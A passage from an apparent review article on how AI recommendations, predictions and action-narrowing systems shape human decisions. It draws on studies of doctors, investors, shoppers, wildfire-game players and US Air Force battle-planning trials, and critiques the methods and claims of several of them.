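Other results don't fit the simplicity account well. Doctors rated the three formats about equally easy to use and useful. They also switched to a treatment on the list at least as readily as to the single recommendation, whereas they should have ignored the list more if it had been so hard to take in that it had little effect on their thinking. The researchers didn't measure mental effort or report decision times by format.

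Clashing advice may also fail to make doctors recheck the patient's data. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) fitted doctors with eye-tracking glasses in a simulated ward. When the AI's recommendations were unsafe, the doctors looked more at its screen but no more at the patient's chart or monitor. Only 19 doctors gave usable eye-tracking data, and they had examined the patient just before the advice appeared, so they may have rethought the case from memory.

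A simpler explanation is that the treatments on the lists were often wrong. In *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, Altinger, Maher and colleagues (2025) ran a trial in which every suggestion was reasonable. They gave 402 primary care physicians two written cases. The existing plan was an opioid for back pain in one and referral to a surgeon for hip pain in the other. The physicians could keep the plan or choose an alternative that used an anti-inflammatory drug. They chose an alternative in 44% of decisions when offered one, and in 62% when offered two or more.

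That result contradicts an experiment by Redelmeier and Shafir, in which a second alternative made physicians more likely to keep the existing plan. Chance could explain part of the increase, since someone picking at random would also choose an alternative more often when there were more of them. But it wouldn't explain why offering three or four drugs in the back-pain case had no more effect than offering two.

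A longer list can lead doctors to abandon a plan they would otherwise have kept. This helps when every option on the list is acceptable, but with the sepsis lists it often meant choosing a worse treatment. That would explain the poor results without assuming that longer lists take more mental effort, though not why doctors adapted a single bad recommendation more successfully than a bad list. Perhaps people choose from a list more readily than they modify an option on it, but the experiment doesn't test that. There may also be little difference to explain, since decision quality didn't differ significantly between the list and the single recommendation.

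### Written cases and real wards

Doctors took a median of 106 seconds to decide on a case. They couldn't examine the patient, do an ultrasound scan, or give a little fluid and come back in an hour to see whether it had worked. Twenty-two of those who commented said this kind of information would help them decide. A doctor with more time might check a recommendation more carefully or find more reasons to agree with it. Sivaraman and colleagues didn't vary the time available, but the pathology experiment described later did.

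The results also depend on the quality of the AI's advice. The AI did badly on these six patients partly because the researchers had selected complicated ones, so 31.8% is no guide to how it would perform in an ordinary ward. With a better model, adapting the recommendation could make decisions worse, because doctors would more often be changing advice that was already right. The quality scores are expert opinions, and nobody knows whether the "optimal" treatments would have saved more lives.

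Festor and colleagues used a setting closer to real practice. In their simulated ward, 38 intensive-care doctors examined a mannequin, read a paper chart and could question a nurse, played by a researcher. They prescribed doses before and after seeing an AI recommendation that the researchers had made up. The doctors said they would stop the AI from automatically giving its recommended dose for 83% of the unsafe recommendations. The figure was 92% when requests for a senior colleague's opinion were included.

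These doctors seem much better at catching bad advice than the ones who read written cases, but their task was easier. The unsafe recommendations were extreme overdoses or underdoses, whereas a poor recommendation in the other experiment could be one square from the best treatment. They had also committed to a dose before the advice appeared, which may have made them harder to sway. They would also have stopped 29% of the safe recommendations, so some of their success may reflect a general reluctance to let the AI act.

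### Which treatments doctors considered

Unlike these experiments, the think-aloud study recorded the treatments that doctors considered and rejected. Sivaraman and colleagues write that, without advice, the doctors rarely considered several workable treatments for a patient, possibly because they preferred to try something small and watch the response.

For one patient, the AI widened the range of treatments doctors considered. The patient, whom the researchers called Richard Sullivan, was a man in his seventies with a history of heart failure. He needed more and more oxygen, possibly because he had received too much fluid. Every version of the AI display for his case mentioned diuretics, though not always as a recommendation. Of the 19 doctors who saw one of these displays, 12 considered giving him diuretics and nine decided to. Only one of the six doctors without AI considered it. One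 doctor who saw the AI said, "I wouldn't necessarily have thought about" diuretics unless his breathing got worse.

The groups are small, and by Fisher's exact test chance alone would produce a gap this large about 7% of the time. The gap is still direct evidence that seeing a treatment on the screen can be enough to bring it to mind. Looking only at final choices would miss this effect, because three of the doctors considered diuretics and decided against them.

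Seeing what other doctors did could have the opposite effect. One physician wanted to stop a patient's fluids and give diuretics, then saw on the display that "pretty much nobody did that" and looked for another way to deal with the excess fluid. The researchers saw doctors drop a plan for this reason in four cases. A treatment may be rare because it is dangerous or because most doctors haven't thought of it, and doctors couldn't tell which from the display.

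Some doctors wanted fewer options. One asked why the screen should show treatments that no reasonable doctor would choose, and suggested that the AI predict what the doctor might do and delete the rest. A later experiment used a wildfire game to test this kind of restriction.

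## Laboratory tests of how AI predictions and suggestions change what people explore

Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, told participants that an AI had predicted what they would choose, and kept the prediction hidden until they had chosen. Unlike the pilots and doctors in the earlier experiments, the participants received no advice about which option to take. Across four online studies with 1,305 people, being told about the prediction led some of them to give up a guaranteed reward.

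### Newcomb's problem for three dollars

The studies adapt Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A participant sees two boxes, A and B, and may take both or only Box B, keeping whatever is inside. Box A always holds $1. Box B holds $3 if an AI predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it predicted that the participant would take both. The AI makes its prediction before the participant chooses, so the choice cannot change what the boxes hold.

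| Choice | AI predicted "only Box B" | AI predicted "both boxes" |
|---|---|---|
| Only Box B | $3 | $0 |
| Both boxes | $4 | $1 |

Taking both boxes pays a dollar more whatever the AI predicted. Decision theorists call this argument for taking both causal reasoning. But if the AI is nearly always right, most people who take only Box B leave with $3, while most who take both leave with $1. Someone who treats their own choice as evidence of what the AI predicted will therefore take only Box B. This is called evidential reasoning, and philosophers still disagree about which kind of reasoning is correct.

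Even an evidential reasoner needs some confidence in the AI to take only Box B. If the AI is right with probability p, taking only Box B pays 3p on average and taking both boxes pays 1 + 3(1 − p), so taking only Box B pays more only when p is above two-thirds. In Nozick's version, with $1,000 in one box and a possible $1 million in the other, p only has to be above 50.05%.

Naito and Shirado did not tell participants how accurate the AI was, and no AI actually predicted anything. In the first study, the program put $3 in Box B for all 100 people who were told about an AI, and 41 of them took only Box B. Another 100 people were told that a random picker wheel had determined the contents, and 26 of them took only Box B.

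The second study, with 601 people, found a larger gap. About 15% took only Box B when a random generator filled it, compared with 45% when the instructions mentioned an AI. Some participants first exchanged eight messages with a chatbot, which the researchers had instructed to make them feel "Understood" and "Predicted". It asked about their last expensive purchase and their attitude to luck, described their personality, and ended by saying it knew what they would do. The conversation made no difference, with 42% of these participants taking only Box B.

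Naito and Shirado write that over 40% of participants treated the AI as an authority on their own behaviour. That figure is too high, because some people take only Box B even when a wheel has filled it. Compared with the wheel, the AI raised the share of people who took only Box B by 15 percentage points in the first study and by 27 to 30 in the second.

Everyone who took only Box B earned $1 less than if they had taken both boxes. Averaged over everyone who heard about the AI, the loss was about 43 cents per person. The researchers report this as a loss of between 10.7% and 42.9%, because the most a person could earn was $4 when Box B was full and $1 when it was empty.

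### Fewer options or a belief about the AI

Both choices stayed on the screen throughout, so the narrowing in the paper's title must refer to the payoffs people considered. Naito and Shirado explain that a person who takes only Box B appears to have reduced the four possible payoffs to the two in which the AI is right. That person may still have weighed both options. One participant wrote that they would normally take both boxes, but that assuming the AI was highly accurate "completely changed my strategy". This participant compared the two options and changed their mind about what each would pay.

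So the experiment is better evidence of a belief about the predictor than of a smaller option set, though it isn't clear which belief. After choosing, participants estimated on average that the AI would predict their choice correctly about 62% of the time. At that accuracy, taking only Box B is worth $1.86 and taking both is worth $2.14, so even someone who treats their own choice as evidence of the AI's prediction should take both. Some participants presumably gave estimates above two-thirds, where taking only Box B is worth more, but people who took only Box B didn't rate the AI significantly more accurate than people who took both.

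The researchers propose that the choice also depends on "internal coherence", meaning how far people expect to act as they had anticipated acting. Two people may both think the AI predicts them well, but only one connects this to the choice they are about to make. This is possible, but the researchers estimated coherence for whole groups from the same choices it was supposed to explain, rather than measuring it directly. Their model with a mixture of causal and evidential reasoning also fitted the data only slightly better than the model with evidential reasoning alone.

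Some participants were trying to outwit the AI, including three of the six people the paper quotes to illustrate taking only Box B. One thought the AI would expect a risk-averse person to be cautious and take both boxes, and so took only Box B. But if the AI had predicted both boxes, Box B was empty and taking it alone would pay nothing, so these people made the worst available choice given their own guess. People who liked taking risks were more likely to take only Box B. So were people who knew more about AI, which makes ignorance of the technology an unlikely explanation.

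The third study used written scenarios that look more like lost opportunities. In one, a company has interviewed a job applicant and makes an offer only if an AI predicts that the applicant won't interview elsewhere. The company has already made its decision, so an applicant who turns down an interview with a second, equally attractive company gains nothing and loses a chance of a job. Across this and two similar scenarios, people gave up the extra opportunity in 26.7% of cases with an AI prediction, 36.6% with a prediction by human experts, and 10.6% with no prediction, so the effect isn't specific to AI. These choices were hypothetical, and again the participants could see both options.

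### When the predictions kept failing

In the last study, 201 people played five rounds and saw the AI's prediction and their own payoff after each. For half of them, the AI always predicted "both boxes", which left Box B empty. About half of the participants took only Box B at first, but in the group whose Box B was always empty, the share fell to 30.6% by the final round, as people found that the choice paid nothing.

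That is still twice the 15.3% in the earlier random condition, and Naito and Shirado conclude that the AI's influence persisted through five failed predictions in a row. This overstates the result, because nobody had seen more than four outcomes before making the fifth choice, and anyone who had taken both boxes had seen the AI predict correctly. The share of people taking only Box B also doesn't show whether the same people kept taking it or different people tried it at different times. And the comparison group came from another study, in which people played once.

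For the other half, the AI always predicted "only Box B", and the share taking only that box stayed steady. A person who did so every round collected $3 each time and saw five correct predictions. They would have seen no evidence against the belief that taking both boxes would have emptied Box B, although taking both would actually have paid $4. This is the closest the experiment comes to showing a belief that stops people exploring, but the group averages can't show how many people never tried taking both boxes.

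Participants did learn something about the AI, although their average estimate of its accuracy barely moved from 57.6%. According to the researchers' regression, estimates rose by about one point a round in the group where the AI always predicted "both boxes" and fell by slightly more in the other group. The AI's actual accuracy across both groups rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, although its predictions never changed. Naito and Shirado compare this rise to a self-fulfilling prophecy, but it also looks a lot like the result of people learning to avoid an empty box.

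### Learning about invented aliens

An algorithm can also influence which alternatives people know about. Bahg, Sloutsky and Turner (2025) studied this in *Algorithmic personalization of information can cause inaccurate generalization and overconfidence*, published in the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General*. Participants learned to sort crystal-like "aliens" into eight categories using six features, such as brightness and curvature. The aliens were invented so that nobody would have prior opinions about them. Grey boxes covered the features, and participants clicked to uncover the ones they wanted to see. They studied 128 aliens before the test. Dolan (2025), in *Personalization algorithms create an illusion of competence, study finds*, reports that the researchers recruited 343 people and analysed data from 200.

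One group saw every category equally often and had to uncover all six features. A second group chose which categories to study. Three more groups saw aliens picked by an algorithm adapted from YouTube's recommendation system.

The algorithm estimated how likely each person was to uncover each feature as (times uncovered + 1) / (aliens seen + 2), so every estimate started at 50%. After ten aliens, the estimate was 10/12, or 83%, for a feature the person had uncovered nine times and 17% for one they had uncovered once. The algorithm used these estimates to predict how many features the person would uncover on each of 32 possible aliens, then drew the next alien from the 12 with the highest predictions. It was designed to get as many clicks as possible, whether or not the person learned anything. For one of the three groups, the program also revealed features in order of how often the person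 had uncovered them, starting with the most frequent.

People in the personalised groups came to focus on fewer features, most clearly in two of the three. People who chose their own categories spread their clicks fairly evenly. They are the more useful comparison, since the first group had no choice about which features to uncover. The difference suggests that people don't narrow their attention this much when they choose for themselves, although choosing what to study may also have kept them more interested.

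The algorithm also showed people fewer categories. In the two versions of the task that the main article covers, 109 of the 120 people in the personalised groups never saw at least one of the eight categories. They could still choose the labels of unseen categories in the test, but they rarely did, according to The Debrief's *Personalization Algorithms Are Quietly Changing How Your Brain Learns, New Study Warns*. Instead, they assigned the unfamiliar aliens to categories they already knew.

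This result is closer to a smaller option set than anything in the Newcomb studies, because the right answer was available and people passed over it. Their choice was understandable, since someone who has seen 128 aliens and none from a particular category has good reason to think the category is rare, if the sample is fair. The participants didn't know that an algorithm had selected the sample.

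The evidence on accuracy depends on the measure. Bahg and colleagues report Bayes factors, which measure how many times more likely the results are if personalisation did harm than if it made no difference. The factors ranged from about 4 to 30 for the full pattern of which categories people confused. For the share of correct answers, they were between 3 and 10 when the categories had no set arrangement. When the categories formed a ring, each resembling its neighbours, the factors for correct answers were only 1.4 to 2.2, which is very little evidence either way. Another test, in which people judged whether two aliens belonged together, showed no reliable sign of harm.

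The researchers also tested a third arrangement of categories, which they left out of the main article. Personalisation had no visible effect in that arrangement. Even people who had seen everything kept confusing neighbouring categories, and the researchers say they had failed to control the difficulty. That is a fair reason to discount the result, but the harm appeared in only two of the three arrangements.

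Participants rated their confidence from 0 to 10. Those in the personalised groups were often very confident about wrong answers, particularly for categories they had hardly seen. SciTechDaily's *How Your Online Feed Gives You the Illusion of Knowing More* quotes Bahg as saying they were more confident when wrong than when right. The finding about unfamiliar categories comes partly from an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated. *The effects of personalization on category learning*, a 2022 conference abstract by Bahg, Day and colleagues, proposes that people may be overconfident because they assume the features they haven't uncovered resemble the ones they have. A person who checks only brightness would then see a bright alien, assume they know its other five features, and feel sure of the answer.

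### Agents that choose for people

AI agents can now book restaurants or buy groceries without asking the user to pick. *The Basic B*** Effect* tests how letting an agent choose affects the variety of choices. It distinguishes between how much a person's choices differ from the mainstream and how varied that person's choices are.

The variety within each person's recommendations and the variety between people's recommendations can move in opposite directions. Suppose Ana mostly watches horror films and sometimes documentaries, while Ben mostly watches romances and sometimes westerns. An agent with no data about them might give both the same ten hits from several genres. A personalised agent might give Ana ten horror films and Ben ten romances. Their lists would then have nothing in common, but Ana would get no documentaries and Ben would get no westerns.

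In the first of two studies, the researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, make 50 choices for each of 1,000 Facebook users, each between two pages the user already followed. A generic agent received no information about the user, while a personalised one received their age, gender, ten other pages they followed and a summary of their posts. The table gives the change, in standard deviations, from picking one page of each pair at random.

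| Measure | Generic agent | Personalised agent |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from popular taste | −0.21 | −0.08 |
| Spread over topics | −0.21 | −0.31 |
| Spread over followers' psychological profiles | +0.12 | −0.09 |

Personalisation kept users further from the mainstream but narrowed their range, while the generic agent broadened it on one measure. These differences are small, perhaps because the agents could choose only among pages the user already liked. The baseline also picks at random between two known interests, so it doesn't show how the user would have chosen.

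In the second study, 348 people picked 10 to 15 films, books or podcasts from a catalogue of 150. The gap between the agents was much larger than in the first study. The generic agent's choices were 2.2 standard deviations less distinctive than people's own, while the personalised agent's were 0.74 standard deviations more distinctive. Yet the personalised agent's choices covered a narrower range of topics and were less psychologically varied than the generic agent's.

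In the same study, people's own choices were about as distinctive and varied when ChatGPT had sorted the catalogue, even to suit their personal tastes, as when the order was random. A ranked list therefore doesn't necessarily narrow what people choose. But participants had to pick at least ten items, which gave them a reason to keep looking, and someone choosing a single film might well stop at the top row. People who hand the choice over to the AI may weigh no options at all.

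### Recommending or building on the user's reasoning

Recommendations can also bring up options that people would have missed. Reicherts, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, compared two AI assistants in a simulated investment task. The 21 participants put together a portfolio for an imaginary, rather cautious 40-year-old who wanted to invest for about ten years. To spread the risk, they chose from 31 funds covering different regions, industries and investment strategies.

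Each participant used two AI assistants. RecommendAI suggested a set of funds based on the participant's current portfolio. With ExtendAI, participants first wrote down which funds they meant to buy or sell and why. The assistant then inserted comments in bold into their text, pointing out possible gaps in the reasoning.

RecommendAI gave people more new ideas and took less mental effort. Some used its suggestions to explore directions they hadn't been considering. ExtendAI fitted better into people's own thinking, helped them reflect, and led to slightly better decisions. Participants were evenly split over which they preferred, and their preferences depended on their personality, expertise and way of making decisions.

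The difference in decision quality is weak evidence because the study had 21 participants and no objectively right portfolio. The difference in what the assistants were useful for is more informative, and resembles the distinction between generating and evaluating options in the research on pilots. A recommendation can supply an option the user hadn't thought of, while comments on the user's reasoning help mainly with options the user is already considering.

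The task probably matters too. A suggested fund easily widens an investor's options because the investor can add it and keep the others, whereas a pilot can fly only one route and so stops searching after accepting a suggestion. Inexperienced investors also tend to overlook that funds may rise and fall together, so they struggle to judge on their own whether another fund would spread the risk.

Reicherts and colleagues also describe an aviation experiment by Zhang and colleagues that compared recommendations with continuous support. With continuous support, the AI displayed relevant information and highlighted constraints at nearby airports, without suggesting which airport to use. Pilots accepted this support better than recommendations and overrelied on it less often. Combining the two made their decisions faster.

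## A wildfire game in which AI limits the choices

The pilots, doctors and investors in the earlier experiments were free to ignore the software. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Eleni Straitouri, Stratis Tsirtsis and two colleagues report an experiment in which the software restricted people's choices. In it, 1,600 people fought simulated wildfires while an AI agent blocked the actions it rated worst. At the best level of restriction, people did about 30% better than without the AI, and over 2% better than the AI alone.

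Players didn't have to judge when to follow or override a recommendation, because the system never showed which of the remaining actions the agent ranked highest.

### The game

The forest is a grid of 100 tiles, each healthy, burning or burnt. On each turn the player puts out one burning tile, which then counts as burnt. The other fires may spread to neighbouring tiles, and each goes out by itself after three turns. The game ends when nothing is burning, and the score is the number of healthy tiles left.

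Each healthy tile has one to nine trees, and tiles with more trees catch fire more easily. On a tile with three trees, each burning neighbour has a 30% chance per turn of setting it alight. With two burning neighbours, the chance is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51%. A good player therefore has to work out which fire is about to reach dense forest.

The AI agent is a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates how well the rest of the game will go after each possible action. It learned by playing 150,000 practice games without human involvement. The researchers designed the system for situations in which the person has information the computer lacks, such as when a doctor has talked to the patient. In the game, however, the agent and the player had the same map of the forest, so players could improve on the agent's choices only by reading it better.

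Players could still see the blocked fires, which appeared faded on the screen, so the system limited their actions without hiding what was happening.

### How the system removes actions

On each turn, the agent scores every burning tile as a target for water. The system rescales the scores so that the best tile gets 1 and the worst gets 0. It always keeps the best tile, and it keeps another tile with scaled score s if

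s + W ≥ 1 − ε

The parameter ε (epsilon) sets how much freedom the player has. At ε = 1 the player can choose any burning tile, and at ε = 0 usually only the agent's top-ranked tile is left. W is a small random boost that averaged about 0.008 in the experiment.

In an example with invented numbers, five tiles are burning. For each one, the agent estimates how many more tiles the forest will lose if the player puts it out.

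| Tile put out | Estimated loss | Scaled score | Available at ε = 0.1 | Available at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 1.00 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 21 | 0.95 | Yes | Yes |
| C | 24 | 0.80 | No | Yes |
| D | 32 | 0.40 | No | No |
| E | 40 | 0.00 | No | No |

The random boost matters only for tiles near the cut-off. At ε = 0.19, tile C needs a boost of at least 0.01, which it gets about a third of the time. The boost makes C's chance of being available rise gradually with ε instead of jumping from 0 to 1 at ε = 0.2. This makes it easier to search for the best value of ε.

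The number of options changes from turn to turn, because the system keeps several tiles when their scores are close and only one when it stands out. But the rescaling can exaggerate small differences. If three tiles had estimated losses of 20, 20.5 and 21, their scaled scores would be 1, 0.5 and 0, and at ε = 0.1 the player would almost always have to take the top one, even though the worst would lose only one more tile. This matters little in the game, but it would matter more to a doctor with a good reason to prefer the second option.

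### Finding the best level of restriction

If ε is too low, the player can't correct the agent's mistakes, and if it is too high, the player can make bad mistakes of their own. The researchers treat the choice of ε as a bandit problem, in which each value is like a slot machine whose average payout is unknown and can be learned only by playing.

Their algorithm gradually concentrates its trials on the most promising values between 0 and 1. It first splits the range in half and tries the midpoint of each half, 0.25 and 0.75, in four games each. It discards a half whose average result is too far behind the best, then splits whatever remains and plays 16 games at each new midpoint. The next round uses 64 games per midpoint, and the margin for discarding an interval halves each time.

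This works only if similar values of ε give similar results, since otherwise the result at a midpoint would be a poor guide to the rest of its interval. The researchers prove that the random boost guarantees this by limiting how much the average result can change for a given change in ε, a property called Lipschitz continuity.

They tested the algorithm on data they had already collected from players. It came closer to the best setting than a simpler method that spread the same number of trials evenly over 100 values. But it needed many trials. The run they show in detail had a budget of 30,000 simulated games, almost twice as many as people had played.

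### What the players achieved

The researchers recruited the players online. Each completed a tutorial and a comprehension check, then played ten games at various levels of restriction. The top 10% of scorers earned double pay. The players completed 16,000 games in total, 400 at each value of ε.

Players did best at values of about 0.08 to 0.12, where their total reward was 29.65% higher than that of people playing without restrictions and 2.31% higher than that of the agent playing alone.

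The reward is roughly minus the number of tiles that catch fire, so the first figure means about 30% fewer tiles lost, not 30% more forest saved. If unaided players lost 100 tiles over several games, players with the system would lose about 70 and the agent alone would lose about 72. Almost all the improvement came from the agent, so someone who only wanted to save the forest could let the AI play by itself and do nearly as well. The combined system is more useful when a person has to make the decision or knows things the AI doesn't.

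The small advantage over the agent is statistically significant (p = 0.01). But the researchers appear to have chosen the best settings using the same games they used to measure the benefit. This favours settings that did well by luck, so the true advantage may be smaller than 2.31%. However, several settings beat the agent, so luck is less likely to explain the whole difference.

The researchers also write that their method ensures, by design, that a person using it does at least as well on average as the person or the agent alone. At one end of the range of settings the person plays alone, and at the other the agent essentially does, so the best setting can't be worse than either. The guarantee applies only once someone has found the best setting, and it doesn't cover any improvement over the two, which took an experiment to show.

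The experiment didn't record which fires players considered before choosing, so the results show that removing actions helped, but not how much it changed the options they considered.

### How a person and an AI can beat either alone

Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias (2023), in *When Are Two Lists Better than One?*, offer a mathematical explanation. In their model, an algorithm ranks n options and shows its top k to a person, who picks one. Both make random mistakes. The pair does better than the algorithm alone if the person corrects more decisions than they spoil. They correct a decision by picking the best option when it is on the list but not at the top, and spoil one by passing over the best option when it is at the top.

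Limiting the choices can help even when the person and the algorithm are equally skilled. Suppose there are three options, and each would pick the best one 57% of the time alone. If the algorithm drops the option it ranks last and the person chooses between the other two, the person picks the best one about 60% of the time in the model. The algorithm sometimes drops the best option, but more often it drops one that the person might have chosen by mistake.

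This depends on the person and the algorithm making mistakes independently. Donahue and colleagues also model a person who sees the algorithm's ranking and lets it influence their own. The pair then always does worse, because the person tends to repeat the algorithm's errors instead of correcting them. The wildfire game partly avoided this problem by showing the available fires without ranking them. A program that displays a numbered list may lose the benefit.

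An algorithm can even help by removing a fairly good option. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a driver, Alice, choosing among three routes. She confuses the best route with the second-best in 10% of cases, but never with the worst. A map application that shows only the best and the worst raises her success rate from 90% to 100%. The application helps because it ranks the routes differently from Alice. One that used her ranking would show the two routes she confuses, and wouldn't help.

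The wildfire system instead keeps the highest-scoring actions and removes the lowest. This protects players from blunders but leaves them to choose between close alternatives. A system that also accounted for the mistakes people tend to make might do better. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) found that an algorithm designed to build better sets of options for people outperformed the standard method in simulations of a labelling task.

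### When the best action is missing

The agent's scores are estimates, so the system will sometimes remove the best action. Suppose the agent in the invented example is wrong about tile C, and putting it out would lead to a loss of only 18 tiles. At ε = 0.1, C is unavailable, so a player who has spotted that C is the best choice has to settle for A, which loses 20.

Whether the restriction still helps on average depends on what players would do without it. Suppose an unrestricted player picks C with probability p and otherwise makes the worst choice, E, which loses 40 tiles. The average loss is 18p + 40(1 − p), which is lower than the 20 lost under the restriction only if p is above 91%. Most players would be better off with the restriction. But if C lost just 5 tiles, the restriction would do harm if the player would otherwise pick C more than 57% of the time. The effect of the restriction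 therefore depends partly on how often the system removes the best action and partly on how much better that action was than the ones left.

The agent scores the fires again on every turn, which limits the harm from excluding a tile. If tile C is still burning on the next turn, the player may be able to choose it then. A surgeon who has to choose one operation couldn't go back to an excluded option later.

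An obvious remedy is to let people choose a removed option when they feel sure about it. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested this with 2,751 people, who identified objects such as bears and bicycles in distorted photographs. A computer narrowed 16 possible labels down to a few. The strict version made people choose from these, while the lenient version also let them click "Other" and pick any label.

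The strict version gave better results at every competitive level of restriction, even though people using it were certain to fail whenever the right label was missing, while "Other" gave users of the lenient version a chance. The lenient version must therefore have lost more when the right label was on the list than it gained when the label was missing, presumably because people rejected the list when they should have trusted it. Unaided people were right 76% of the time and the computer 84.8%, so people who overruled it were often replacing a right answer with a wrong one. With a weaker computer or more expert users, the lenient version might give better results.

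Strictly limiting people to the options a system offers still harms some of those it overrules. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) use "counterfactual harm" to describe cases in which a person would have been right alone but fails because of the system. If removing wrong answers never makes a person do worse, this harm occurs exactly when the person would have been right and the right answer is missing from the options. In the same kind of photograph task, they found some harm at every level of restriction. The settings with the highest average accuracy didn't meet a limit of one harmful case in a hundred.

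A hospital could estimate this harm before installing a system by comparing doctors' unaided diagnoses with the lists the system would have shown. Once doctors use the strict version, the records contain only choices it allowed, so they don't show which diagnoses doctors would have made otherwise. The estimate relies on an assumption about people's behaviour that can't be tested directly. Replacing it with a weaker, testable assumption gives only a range, which is often wide. The method also treats all errors as equally bad.

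*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) raises a related objection to conformal prediction, the usual way of building such lists. The method guarantees that the list will include the right answer in a chosen share of cases, but decision-makers may care more about how serious their errors are or how long the list is. The paper also argues that researchers still don't understand well how people use these lists.

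### Using restriction outside a game

The wildfire system needs a goal that everyone agrees on and that a computer can measure. The players and the agent shared the goal of saving as many tiles as possible. If one tile had contained a village and the agent lacked that information, it might have removed the option to fight the fire that mattered most.

It also needs many similar decisions with quick results, so that the algorithm can find a good value of ε. The experiment cost £5,280, because each game was short and losing a forest did no real harm. A hospital would have to wait much longer for the results of each treatment, and bad settings would harm patients. The hospital could start with simulated doctors, as the researchers did with simulated players based on 200 games by 30 volunteers, but the results would then depend on how well the simulation matched real doctors.

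Finally, the agent has to keep a good action available most of the time. The wildfire agent was much better than the players, so its restrictions usually helped. The sepsis lists often recommended poor treatments, and forcing doctors to choose from them would have removed their main protection, the ability to choose something else. Even a good agent can become unreliable when conditions change, and a value of ε that once worked well may then be too strict. The wildfire system used the same value on every turn, so it couldn't give players more freedom in situations where the agent tended to make mistakes.

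### How many options to show

An online shop has a different problem, because shoppers want different things and the assistant has only partial information about each shopper's preferences. Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria (2026), in *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search*, work out how many products it should show. A shopper can put effort into describing their preferences in more detail or into looking through a longer list. They use a model to find the combination that gives the best match after subtracting both kinds of effort.

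The answer depends on how the assistant chooses products. If it draws them at random from its estimate of what the shopper might like, then at some levels of effort the shopper should give a partial description and look through several products. When describing preferences takes too much effort, the shopper should say nothing and just browse.

A more sophisticated assistant gives extra weight to what the shopper said. For products with many features, the shopper should then rely entirely on either describing or browsing, whichever is easier. If describing is easier, the shopper should describe their preferences carefully and the assistant should show one product; otherwise, the shopper should skip the description and look through a list. A single recommendation can therefore be the best choice even when the assistant's only aim is to help the shopper. Dong and colleagues give the example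 of a long research report, where reading several versions would take too much time.

When a list is worthwhile, its ideal length n grows exponentially with d, the number of features that matter to the shopper. The formula is n = e^(αd), where α depends on the costs. The researchers give an example with 15 features, α = 0.15 and 15 recommendations, but the formula gives about nine recommendations for those values. With 30 features and the same α, it gives 90.

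These numbers depend heavily on how the model measures the effort of browsing. It assumes that going from one product to two takes as much extra effort as going from 50 to 100. If every additional product took the same effort to check, the best lists would be much shorter.

The model also assumes that the shopper always recognises the best product on the list. This may be roughly true of headphones, but doctors often chose poor treatments from the sepsis lists. When people struggle to tell good options from bad ones, each extra option is worth less than in the model and gives them another chance to choose badly.

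## US Air Force trials in which software proposes battle plans

In 2025 the US Air Force tested software that can produce hundreds of options for a single military problem. The trials are part of a series called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Programmers get two weeks to build tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, and the battle managers try the tools in a simulated war. The Air Force has published figures on how many plans the software produced, how fast, and how many would have worked, but almost nothing on how many plans anyone looked at.

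The first trial took place in April 2025. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reports that American and Canadian staff went through one combat scenario without AI and then a similar one with it. They produced three times as many valid solutions with AI, and the Air Force said the software made about as many errors as people did. Some of the gain may have come from practice, since the run with AI came second.

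### DASH 2: choosing weapons

For DASH 2, held in Las Vegas in July 2025, six companies and a team of Air Force programmers built tools to "match effectors", which means choosing the best available weapon system to destroy a target. One target may need weapons on two aircraft, a supporting intelligence plane and a data link. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) describes the software's output as a ranked list of weapon systems, often with reasons for the ranking.

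The U.S. Department of War published the official results in *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). The software made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than teams working without it. Two companies' tools each produced over 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. The software was about as accurate as people.

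Major General Robert Claude, a member of the team behind the trials, was more cautious when he spoke to reporters that September. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) quotes him as saying that people took about 16 minutes to produce three plans and the AI took about eight seconds to produce ten, but that the AI's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he said the software might, for example, choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. A mistake like that is easy to miss because the rest of the plan may be fine. Captain Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, told DefenseScoop that the tools also gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message.

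The press release and Claude's remarks can both be true, because software can match people's accuracy and still produce many bad plans if people produce many too. Neither account gives the human error rate. According to the release, about 70% of one company's recommendations were valid, and a single change to its algorithm would have raised this to more than 90%, so one flaw was behind at least two-thirds of the invalid recommendations. A battle manager can't escape that kind of error by going further down the list, because if the program ignores cloud, for example, later suggestions may fail for the same reason as the first.

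The published numbers are also hard to reconcile. By Claude's figures, the AI produced about three times as many plans as people, not 30 times, and finished 120 times as fast. Colonel John Ohlund, whose team leads the trials, told DefenseScoop that the AI was 16 times as fast. The two officers may have been describing different tools, or the software may have generated hundreds of plans, discarded most of them before anyone saw them, and displayed ten. Nobody has published enough detail to check either explanation.

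### DASH 3: writing whole plans

In September 2025, DASH 3 moved on to courses of action, the military term for complete plans that a commander can choose between. Seven teams of programmers again took part, this time with American, Canadian and British operators. Some problems were routine, such as planning an airstrike or rerouting aircraft after damage to their home base. Others were more obscure, such as investigating an odd electromagnetic signal or protecting a disabled Navy ship as it drifted.

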